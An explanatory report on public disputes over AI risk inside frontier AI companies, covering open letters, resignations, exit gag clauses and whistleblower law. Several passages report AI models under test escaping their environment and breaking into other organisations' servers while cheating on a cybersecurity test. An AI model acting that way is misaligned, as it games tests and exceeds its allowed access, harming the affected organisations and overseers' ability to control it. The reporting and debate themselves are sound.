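# When executives and research leaders at one company publicly disagree on AI risk

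## What counts as public disagreement about AI risk inside one company?

On 28 July 2026, Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist for AI, signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing the advance of AI. The same day, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal opinion piece in which he called it surprising that the discussion among AI developers was "so filled with doom".

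Executives and research leaders at the same AI company have publicly contradicted each other since at least 2023 over how dangerous the technology is and what to do about it. The documented cases come from Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each is a frontier company (one that trains the most capable general AI models) or close to being one. These companies largely set their own safety budgets, and they advise the governments that might regulate them. So it matters whom outsiders believe when insiders disagree, and whether the disagreement changes anything.

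### Who disagrees with whom

Here, an executive is someone who decides for the company on money, products or policy, such as a chief executive, a president or a head of global affairs. A research leader, such as a chief scientist or the head of a safety team, has scientific authority in the company, with or without control of a budget. The roles can overlap, as they do for Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who has an executive's title and authority over research. He warned in November 2026 that humans might lose control of AI, as Giella (2026) reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. He counts as a research leader because Meta's chief executive still makes the final decisions.

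Public disagreement means attributable public statements or acts by people at the same company that conflict on how serious an AI risk is or what to do about it. Acts include resigning, signing a letter or a court brief, and signing a contract that the chief scientist has argued against. Many of these people say they are speaking in a personal capacity. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, did this in September 2026 before writing that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The disclaimer means that the company has not approved the statement, but the statement is still public.

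Signing an open letter does not always meet the test of conflict. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed "Pacing the Frontier", the same letter as Zhao (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). But his signature was in line with company policy, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Zhao's signature does appear to conflict with Meta's position, because Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026) presents Zuckerberg's article as opposing the letter. Even so, the conflict is milder than it looks. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers asked for mechanisms to be ready in case of need, not for anyone to slow down now, and a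 person could want that while still thinking the talk of doom is overdone.

Public disagreement differs from whistleblowing, which reveals hidden facts. Employees of AI companies made the same distinction in "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a June 2024 open letter. According to the summary in AI for Less Suffering, an online collection of claims about AI, they asked for a culture that permits criticism and, separately, for protection of staff who disclose confidential information after other processes have failed. Reporters sometimes blur the two. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called him a whistleblower in its headline, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what racing would lead to, a judgement a person can make without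 access to secret documents.

Anonymous leaks also fall outside the definition because they cannot show one named leader contradicting another, though they can establish what a company did. For example, the terms of Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon on classified AI work became public through a press report that Google had not confirmed, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

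Disputes over technical strategy are the hardest to separate from disagreements about risk. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, would not lead to human-level intelligence. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that he is also sceptical that AI threatens human existence. The two views support each other, since anyone who thinks current methods won't reach human-level intelligence has less reason to fear them. But only his statements about danger count as public disagreement about risk, because his argument about language models is about engineering.

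### What the danger is supposed to be

Most of the arguments concern either loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, or misuse, in which people use a working system for harmful purposes such as launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press overview published by ABC7 San Francisco, sorts doomsday scenarios in roughly this way and finds no consensus on how likely any of them is. Loss of control stopped being purely hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic soon disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems, and Meta reported a similar case in August.

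Military and surveillance use raises a different problem, because the system may do exactly what its customer wants. People then disagree about which customers and uses a company should accept. Zuckerberg raises a further danger in *The Future is for Everyone*, the version of his article on Meta's own site, where he objects to the view that the dangers of AI can be contained only through "an extreme concentration of power". Someone who fears concentrated power will want to spread the technology widely, while someone who fears misuse may want to restrict it, so ranking people from worried to unworried is too simple.

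Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend. Marks wrote that researchers so far have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing much of the work of designing and training their successors, so that each generation may arrive faster than the last. There are early signs of this. Quartz (2026) reported that by June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude accounted for more than 80% of the code contributions at the company.

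Pacing is deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, usually by agreement among companies or governments. Its advocates distinguish it from a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes as Anthropic's chief executive that pacing "does not mean halting model training" but taking enough time to align and safeguard the models, with outside evaluators to confirm it. Open weights are a model's trained parameters, released so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer cannot recall them once released, so open release comes up in arguments about misuse. Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 letter on open weights, but Amodei wrote in response that the company had never advocated banning them, as Willison records.

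### Three patterns

Sometimes the research leader is less worried than colleagues or rivals. LeCun is a clear example. His chief executive, Zuckerberg, came to sound more cautious than he did. In July 2025, Zuckerberg set out his plans in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) and acknowledged that the risks would require Meta to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Nolan (2025) put this point in the headline *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*.

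More often, the research leader is more worried than the executive. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, publicly opposed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in February 2026 (TelecomLive, *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed*). In March he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which the US government had labelled a supply-chain risk after the company refused the Pentagon's terms (Nolan 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Google later accepted a Pentagon contract for "any lawful governmental purpose", a phrase quoted in Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

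Sometimes both sides see the danger but differ on the response, as at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, its alignment science lead, responded to Coxon's resignation by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, a remark also reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei does not dismiss the danger, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" and thinks that safe AI can be built by going more slowly. The open question between them is whether Anthropic is doing enough. Coxon had been there four months and had no leadership role, but the case belongs in the table because Hubinger and Marks lead teams and still work at the company.

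| Company | Date | Who said or did what | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2023–2025 | LeCun doubts existential risk; Zuckerberg sees reasons for care over open release | Research leader less worried |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | Jan Leike, co-head of the team on aligning superintelligence, resigns and writes that safety has lost out to products | Research leader more worried |
| Microsoft | Mid-2025 | Chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz says a ban on state AI laws would hold the field back; the Financial Times reports that lobbyists for Microsoft and other firms want the ban | Different response |
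| Anthropic | February 2026 | Safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigns | Unclear |
| Google | From February 2026 | Dean opposes mass surveillance and autonomous weapons; Google signs a broad Pentagon contract | Research leader more worried |
| Meta | July 2026 | Zhao signs the pacing letter; Zuckerberg objects to "doom" | Research leader more worried |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Hubinger and Marks support parts of Coxon's warning; Amodei proposes pacing and rejects a pause | Different response |
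| Meta | November 2026 | Wang warns of losing control, four months after Zuckerberg's article | Research leader more worried |

Some of these labels are debatable. Sharma's resignation fits its label poorly because Kara (2026), in *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety*, reads it as a sign of state pressure on company safety teams. On that reading, Sharma's disagreement would be with the government rather than with Anthropic's management.

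### How to tell whether dissent changed anything

Dissent could plausibly affect a company's safety investment, its credibility and its policy positions. Safety investment means the staff, computing power and money the company devotes to reducing risk, and the release delays it accepts for the same purpose. Credibility means whether legislators, researchers, customers and investors believe what the company tells them about danger. Policy positions include what the company asks of lawmakers and what it lobbies against.

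A change that follows a protest was not necessarily caused by it. Coxon announced his resignation on 7 or 8 September (Nolan gives Monday, and Huamani (2026), for the Associated Press, gives Tuesday), and Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown followed on Saturday the 12th, but earlier events suggest that the resignation did not prompt the call. Anthropic had already said in June, as Quartz reported, that a slowdown would be credible if several leading companies stopped under the same conditions and could verify one another, and Amodei signed the pacing letter in July. The September essay added a firmer demand and a commitment to give outside evaluators employee-like access.

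Amodei names two things that convinced him: AI's acceleration of AI research since about the summer, and the Hugging Face incident. He does not list complaints from his staff. This omission is only weak evidence that such complaints didn't influence him, because a chief executive may prefer not to credit a departing employee, though both of his stated reasons predate Coxon's post.

A reversed decision, such as a cancelled contract, a restored budget or a scheduled release held back, would be better evidence than a new statement, which is easier to make. At Google, more than 560 employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, urging him to refuse a classified military deal. The letter did not stop the contract, which, according to The Next Web, was first reported hours later.

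Then there are rival causes, and in September 2026 Anthropic had nearly all of them at once:

- **Incidents.** These are the most awkward, because they push both sides. Marks cited the same kind of break-ins that Amodei did, so the dissent and the change of policy may share a cause without either producing the other.
- **Competition.** OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.
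- **Law.** In early September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate on pacing, in a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026).
- **A coming share sale.** Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public in June. In November Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, an offering of about $81 billion.

The share sale could lead the company to either play down AI risk or emphasize it. A company courting investors has reason to play down talk of extinction, but critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products as dangerously good. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) repeats the charge. With this many pressures at work in the same weeks, one can usually establish only that dissent was one of them.

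The table also has only eight cases from five companies, all included because they were visible. Even on a letter as mild as "Pacing the Frontier", 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, according to a saved copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026). Private arguments leave even less trace. A former colleague of Dean's writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he asked Dean to use his leverage inside Google against the military deal and does not think Dean did, but outsiders cannot check this. People also tend to go public after private persuasion has failed, so the table probably makes dissent look less effective than it is, because it omits the arguments that research leaders won privately.

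## How free are staff to contradict their employer?

A research leader can usually tell the chief executive in a meeting that the company is wrong about a risk. Saying so in public may breach a contract, and even if it doesn't, the speaker may lose money, a job or influence over later decisions.

Confidentiality clauses forbid staff to reveal a company's private information, while non-disparagement clauses forbid them to criticise the company, even when the criticism is true and discloses nothing secret. A non-disparagement clause could prohibit a statement like Evan Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Confidentiality clauses restrict criticism less visibly, because staff may be free to call a company unprepared but unable to share their evidence.

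AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. Anyone who leaves early gives up the unvested shares, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, so a worried employee has a financial reason to wait. Until May 2024, OpenAI staff could not count on keeping even their vested shares, which employees normally treat as theirs for good.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

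On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it, according to the passage that the developer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced that day. Departing staff who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested shares.

Five days later Vox published the paperwork. Departing employees had 60 days to sign a general release or forfeit their vested shares, though in two cases the documents expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then threatened to let him keep his shares but exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company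 can sell. Shares he couldn't sell would be worth little to him, so the new threat was nearly as strong as the old one. It also let OpenAI say truthfully that it had never taken anyone's shares back.

Most people signed. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo did not, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

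Sam Altman apologised on 18 May, writing that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. His signature was on the April 2023 incorporation documents that gave the company these powers over shares, though that does not prove he had read the clause. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew. Markov was hardly a neutral witness, since he had moved to Anthropic by then and made the declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

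OpenAI backed down within a week of the first report. It said it would not cancel vested shares, removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former staff from their promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that a majority of past employees were released. The exception probably mattered most for senior people, who are more likely to have negotiated the same promise from the company. OpenAI did not promise that critics could always sell their shares. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell and that the company did not expect this to change.

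It is hard to know how much criticism the agreements prevented. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online thread about which former employees were still bound, one person who had signed wrote that the strict reading had seemed too absurd to be what the agreement meant. Legal advice later suggested that a court would probably not enforce it. Others may have taken the wording at face value and kept quiet. Press coverage ended the practice without a court ruling or a new law. The company reversed a decision about the freedom to criticise, but this settled nothing about AI risk.

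### The right to warn

Twelve days after OpenAI's retreat, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. The named signers were Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, along with Ramana Kumar, formerly of DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. They argued that staff are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments have little oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower law helps too little because many of the risks are not yet illegal. They asked the companies for four commitments:

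1. No agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risk, and no retaliation through a person's vested shares.
2. A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may also take their concerns to the public if they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

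The fourth request is the most demanding for a company, and the signers softened it by agreeing to use an anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed.

Companies have moved furthest on the letter's first request. OpenAI had conceded most of it before the letter appeared. Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns.

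In October 2026, two DeepMind researchers resigned over Google's military work, which prompted British colleagues to check their contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). They found a non-disparagement clause that outlasts employment. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) cites the Washington Post's reporting that dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clause. Google has since dropped the restriction for new hires but has not changed existing contracts. It told the Post that it did not plan to enforce the clause after people leave, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

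A statement of plans protects staff less than a release, because the company can change its plans. One DeepMind employee argued that if Google cannot enforce the clause, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". British law voids such terms where they would stop a worker from reporting, among other things, a crime or a danger to someone's health or safety, but an objection to a military contract would seldom qualify.

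Even so, some DeepMind staff have spoken out. Alex Turner, while working there as a research scientist, used his own name on X to criticise Google's Pentagon deal, as Fortune (2026) reported. The accounts of the clause are about staff in Britain, so his contract may not have included it.

### Losing the job, or only the influence

Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In October, three more dismissed workers said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026).

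Outsiders can't settle either dispute, and both sides may be partly right. An outspoken employee may also break a rule, and managers may look harder for broken rules among their critics. Whichever account is right, colleagues who can't tell have reason to be careful about speaking out.

Loss of influence is harder to document than dismissal because there is no dismissal letter. Claire Stapleton, who helped organise a 2018 walkout of 20,000 Google employees over sexual harassment, wrote that managers told her she would be demoted, then reversed the decision, at least on paper, after she hired a lawyer. More often, there is probably no threat. Turner wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal. Someone in that position who thinks another month of private argument might work has a good reason not to criticise the company publicly, since doing so could end the discussions.

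### What the law protects

California has the most specific law. *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports certain dangers or breaches of the act, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition covers the head of a safety team, but it may not cover a chief scientist whose job is to build better models, and it leaves out an engineer who notices something alarming in another team's work. Employees who aren't covered can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations.

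The danger must be "specific and substantial" and must result from a catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The act allows an employee to report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate, but does not list journalists or the public.

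Employees who qualify get strong protection. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. This partly meets the letter's second request, although no independent organisation is involved. Luskin (2025) criticises the act's whistleblower provisions overall but credits it for the secure channel and for requiring companies to post notices of workers' rights.

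Federal law has no equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with bipartisan support on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass and improve it. The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring a threshold of 50 casualties. According to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, it would cover both current and former employees.

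The European Union's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors and former staff, and it sometimes protects people who go public, for example if they have already reported a breach and the authorities did not act in time. The directive comes closest to the letter's fourth request, but it protects only disclosures about breaches of the rules.

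### Opinions get less protection

Most of the disagreements between executives and research leaders would fall outside these laws. Jeff Dean objected to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and Google's Pentagon contract is for lawful governmental purposes. Hubinger's estimate that AI could kill everyone within a decade is a forecast about AI in general, and he made it publicly. A separate California law forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities. It might protect someone who signs a letter asking Washington to act, but it would be less useful to someone who only says the chief executive is wrong.

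SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a covered employee with reasonable cause to think the company had made one could report it to the attorney general. But the act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive sincerely thinks the danger is overblown and has some grounds for that view, stating it does not violate the act, so a scientist who contradicts it is not exposing a violation.

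The clearest company rule is in OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). Employees may take part in politics in a personal capacity, including by donating or advising candidates, and they "speak for themselves and not OpenAI". The company published the policy partly to answer questions about its president Greg Brockman's support for a political group called Leading the Future. The policy does not address what happens to a researcher who publicly calls a product unsafe. Anthropic's 2024 commitment is narrower but more useful to such a researcher, because it covers criticism of the company itself. Google told the Washington Post that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety, which is hard to reconcile with the lifetime ban on disparagement in contracts it has chosen not to change.

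### Who gets heard

With so little formal protection, people speak out when they can manage without their employer. Fortune (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, already one of the best-known scientists in the field, left Google that year so that he could discuss AI's risks more openly. A scientist of his standing can expect an audience and an income without the company, but a junior engineer with three years of unvested shares, and perhaps a work visa tied to the job, is in a much weaker position.

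The signatures on *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* fit this pattern. Six of the eight former employees gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did. But the numbers are small, and two years later most of the first signers of "Pacing the Frontier" gave their names, though that letter criticised no employer.

The people who dissent publicly are a poor sample of what staff believe, and their number doesn't show how many colleagues agree with them. Famous people and former employees are overrepresented. Former employees' knowledge of the company goes out of date, and they may now work for a competitor. Staff who stay silent aren't necessarily alarmed, since those who think their company handles risk well have little reason to write open letters.

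## What happened when Meta's chief scientists and its chief executive disagreed?

Two chief scientists at Meta have publicly disagreed with Mark Zuckerberg, from opposite sides. Yann LeCun doubted that the systems Zuckerberg was paying for could lead to superintelligence. Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of Meta's new AI lab in 2025, believes that AI is close to surpassing people and that society might not be ready.

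### LeCun and the language models

LeCun founded Facebook's AI research laboratory, now called FAIR, in 2013. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's top prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both began warning in 2023 that AI might threaten humanity. That June, LeCun told the BBC that such fears were "preposterously ridiculous". He expected machines to become more intelligent than people eventually, but not for many years, and added that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it".

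In interviews he argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, since clever people don't generally want to rule others, and that engineers will choose the goals of the machines they build. He also argued that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, capture too little about the physical world and plan too badly to reach human-level intelligence at any size. He wanted to build "world models" instead, systems that learn to predict what will happen around them and plan accordingly.

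Even if LeCun was right about language models, that would only postpone the danger, since someone may build the better systems he was trying to design. His confidence about safety therefore depended on his claim about goals. The incidents of summer 2026 are some evidence against that claim. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They didn't need a wish to dominate to do this. LeCun could reply that these were language models without the built-in constraints he has proposed for future systems.

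For years LeCun's views suited Meta's strategy. If today's models aren't dangerous, a company risks little by letting anyone download them. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, while OpenAI and Google mostly kept theirs closed. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, according to Fortune (2025). LeCun said much the same. In November 2025, days before he confirmed that he was leaving Meta, he accused people who were publicising an AI-run hacking campaign of scaring the public "so that open source models are regulated out of existence".

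The agreement was convenient for Meta, which earns its money from advertising and could afford to give away what its rivals were selling. But that is no reason to think LeCun was insincere. He had favoured open research before Meta had a large language model to release, and he kept saying the same things after they stopped helping him inside the company.

### The 2025 reorganisation

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and it was poorly received. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Zuckerberg told staff in a memo on 30 June that superintelligence was "coming into sight". He moved Meta's AI work into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and put Wang in charge. LeCun, who had reported to the chief product officer, now reported to Wang, a 28-year-old whose career had been in business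 rather than research.

On 25 July Zuckerberg named Zhao, a researcher hired from OpenAI, chief scientist of the new lab. Zhao would "set the research agenda and scientific direction" and work directly with Zuckerberg and Wang, according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg details Meta's superintelligence plans* (2025). LeCun remained chief scientist of FAIR, so Meta briefly had two chief scientists, but the company was putting its money into Zhao's lab. In October it cut about 600 jobs from the AI unit, including some at FAIR, and spared the group building its most advanced models.

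LeCun confirmed in November that he was leaving to start a company that would develop world models. In January 2026, he told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4, whose test results the team had "fudged a little bit". He called Wang, his new manager, inexperienced and said of him, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." Some people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, wanted LeCun to stop saying in public that language models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence, but he refused.

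This is LeCun's side of the story, and his new company will do better if investors agree with him about language models. But his complaints were about research direction, management and the freedom to say that Meta had bet on the wrong technology. He did not say he left because Zuckerberg was too worried about AI or not worried enough. So the quarrel that ended his time at Meta was mostly about research strategy.

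The disagreement touched on risk in July 2025, when Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, a step away from LeCun's position. Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. Commercial explanations like those in *The Batch* fit that decision at least as well as caution does.

The article *Life After Llama* in *The Batch*, a newsletter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, connects the closed release with Meta's product plans and its wish to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers.

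LeCun's forecast about language models has looked wrong so far. By July 2026, an OpenAI employee, Shantanu Jain, could describe AI as making "frontier math breakthroughs" and the claim was unremarkable. It is still unclear whether the same methods will lead to superintelligence, but Zuckerberg has bet that they will.

### The letter Zhao signed

Jain's remark comes from the comments on "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. The letter, which thezvi reproduces in full, warns that AI companies may soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The letter asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that the world would need "to deliberately pace the frontier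 of automated AI development".

LeCun said in 2023 that people who find a system unsafe simply won't build it. The letter's signers, over a thousand of whom work on such systems or with people who do, think competition makes holding back much harder than it sounds.

The letter's site listed 1,134 names on the first day, according to the copy saved by akrolsmir. The count reached 1,224 on 29 July. Notebookcheck saw 1,293 names on the morning of 30 July, and Willison recorded 1,324 by 2 August. About 86 percent of those 1,324 names were there on the first day, so the organisers must have collected most of them privately. Of the first 1,134 signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta.

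| Company | Senior signers | Company's position by 29 July |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann | Endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer; Saachi Jain, head of safety | Endorsed the letter's aim |
| Google | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; Anca Dragan, vice-president for AI safety and alignment | No known endorsement |
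| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist; Dawn Song, vice-president for AI research; Summer Yue, director of alignment and risk | No known endorsement |

Meta's 62 signers signed the letter on the day Zuckerberg's article appeared, while Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive. The Meta signatures may therefore represent more conviction than the same number at Anthropic. They may also represent very little of Meta, most of whose employees don't work on frontier AI.

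Zhao added a four-sentence comment. He wrote that AI is advancing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for" and that the leading companies are very close to AI that can beat even the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. He said this "will lead to unprecedented social and safety risks". He called for responsible and thoughtful development but didn't mention extinction, a pause or Zuckerberg.

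His colleagues held a wider range of views. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on Meta's platform for safety tests, expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and thought the means of controlling it were not on track to be ready. Song was much more guarded, calling pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world may never need and asking for thresholds based on measured risk. But she thought a workable system would take long preparation and "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis". Lauren Deason, a Meta engineer who works on evaluations, signed but noted that someone still had to define pacing.

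### Zuckerberg's case for giving everyone access

In a Wall Street Journal article quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), Zuckerberg asked who will have access to superintelligence. He set out his full argument on 10 August in an essay of about 6,500 words. He shares Zhao's forecast and expects people to be using superintelligence within the next few years, but he rejects the idea that a few careful institutions should hold it back until it is safe.

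Zuckerberg argues that because people's values conflict, no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, so safety must come from a balance of power. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would become fairer. Likewise, if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would find and repair the weaknesses in their systems. On this view, the most dangerous companies are those that train powerful models and keep them to themselves.

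The lawyer example works because each side's lawyer can answer the other's. Biology is harder, because a person who releases a dangerous pathogen doesn't have to defeat anyone else's AI first. Zuckerberg says this risk calls for additional humility. He proposes controlling physical materials, speeding up the approval of treatments, and adjusting if harmful cases appear. Waiting for cases is reasonable for frauds and minor break-ins, but the first serious biological attack could kill a great many people.

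He also thinks that mass adoption would show that alignment is solved, because billions of people won't trust agents that act against their interests. Yet people use many products that work against their interests in ways they don't notice. And the break-ins of July and August happened during testing, before ordinary customers could judge the agents.

Recursive self-improvement is the biggest problem for his argument, as he partly acknowledges. He writes that a self-improving system could in theory get 100 times more intelligence out of the same electricity, and so end up with more power than everyone else combined. To prevent this, he wants Meta, other frontier companies and cloud providers to direct most of their computing power towards goals set by people. But this only works if his competitors do it too, and he has no way to make them.

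On one important point, Zuckerberg is closer to the letter than his complaint about "doom" suggests. If a self-improving system shows any sign of harmful behaviour, he writes, "we should coordinate and adjust appropriately". The letter is a call for the tools that would make such coordination possible. He and Zhao could both accept slowing down in an emergency, but they differ on whether to build the means to do so beforehand and how much to fear the drawbacks. Zuckerberg warns that any policy delaying American model releases by even a month could add significant risk to the country's lead.

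### Objections to the letter

Some critics thought the letter was too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, objected that "emerging risks" could mean either the recent hacking incidents or the end of humanity. Readers would assume the milder meaning, he argued, while many signers intended the other. He also thought security measures would be futile against self-improving machines. He wrote that the letter should have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

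thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and that the word "stop" would have cost the letter many signatures. That is probably true of Song, at least. Security measures, he added, can be necessary without being enough. Soares himself called the statement progress.

The policy researcher Tim Fist complained instead that the letter neither specified any intervention nor offered evidence that would convince legislators. A longer letter could have done both, though again fewer people would have signed it. One reader of thezvi's blog doubted that the letter would work at all. The reader argued that employees' letters succeed when they put pressure on the employees' own managers, but this letter was trying to persuade a US government that dislikes giving international bodies control over important technology. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a signer, thinks an agreement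 could begin with only the United States and China.

The objection closest to Zuckerberg's is that any power to slow AI could end up in too few hands. Several signers share this worry. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines wrote that many slowdown proposals do concentrate power, but that he signed because a mechanism invented in a crisis would probably be worse. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI signed despite fearing that rules covering only public models would push the strongest systems into private use, where outsiders couldn't examine them. Zuckerberg has nearly the same fear about companies that keep powerful models to themselves. The risk of concentrating power is a better reason to design a way to slow AI carefully than to have none.

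### Did Meta's safety practices change?

Meta published its first framework for catastrophic AI risks in February 2025, having promised governments one at a summit in Seoul the year before. LeCun was still its chief AI scientist, and his low opinion of extinction fears evidently didn't prevent publication. The first version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control. That omission fits LeCun's views, although nothing shows that he influenced it.

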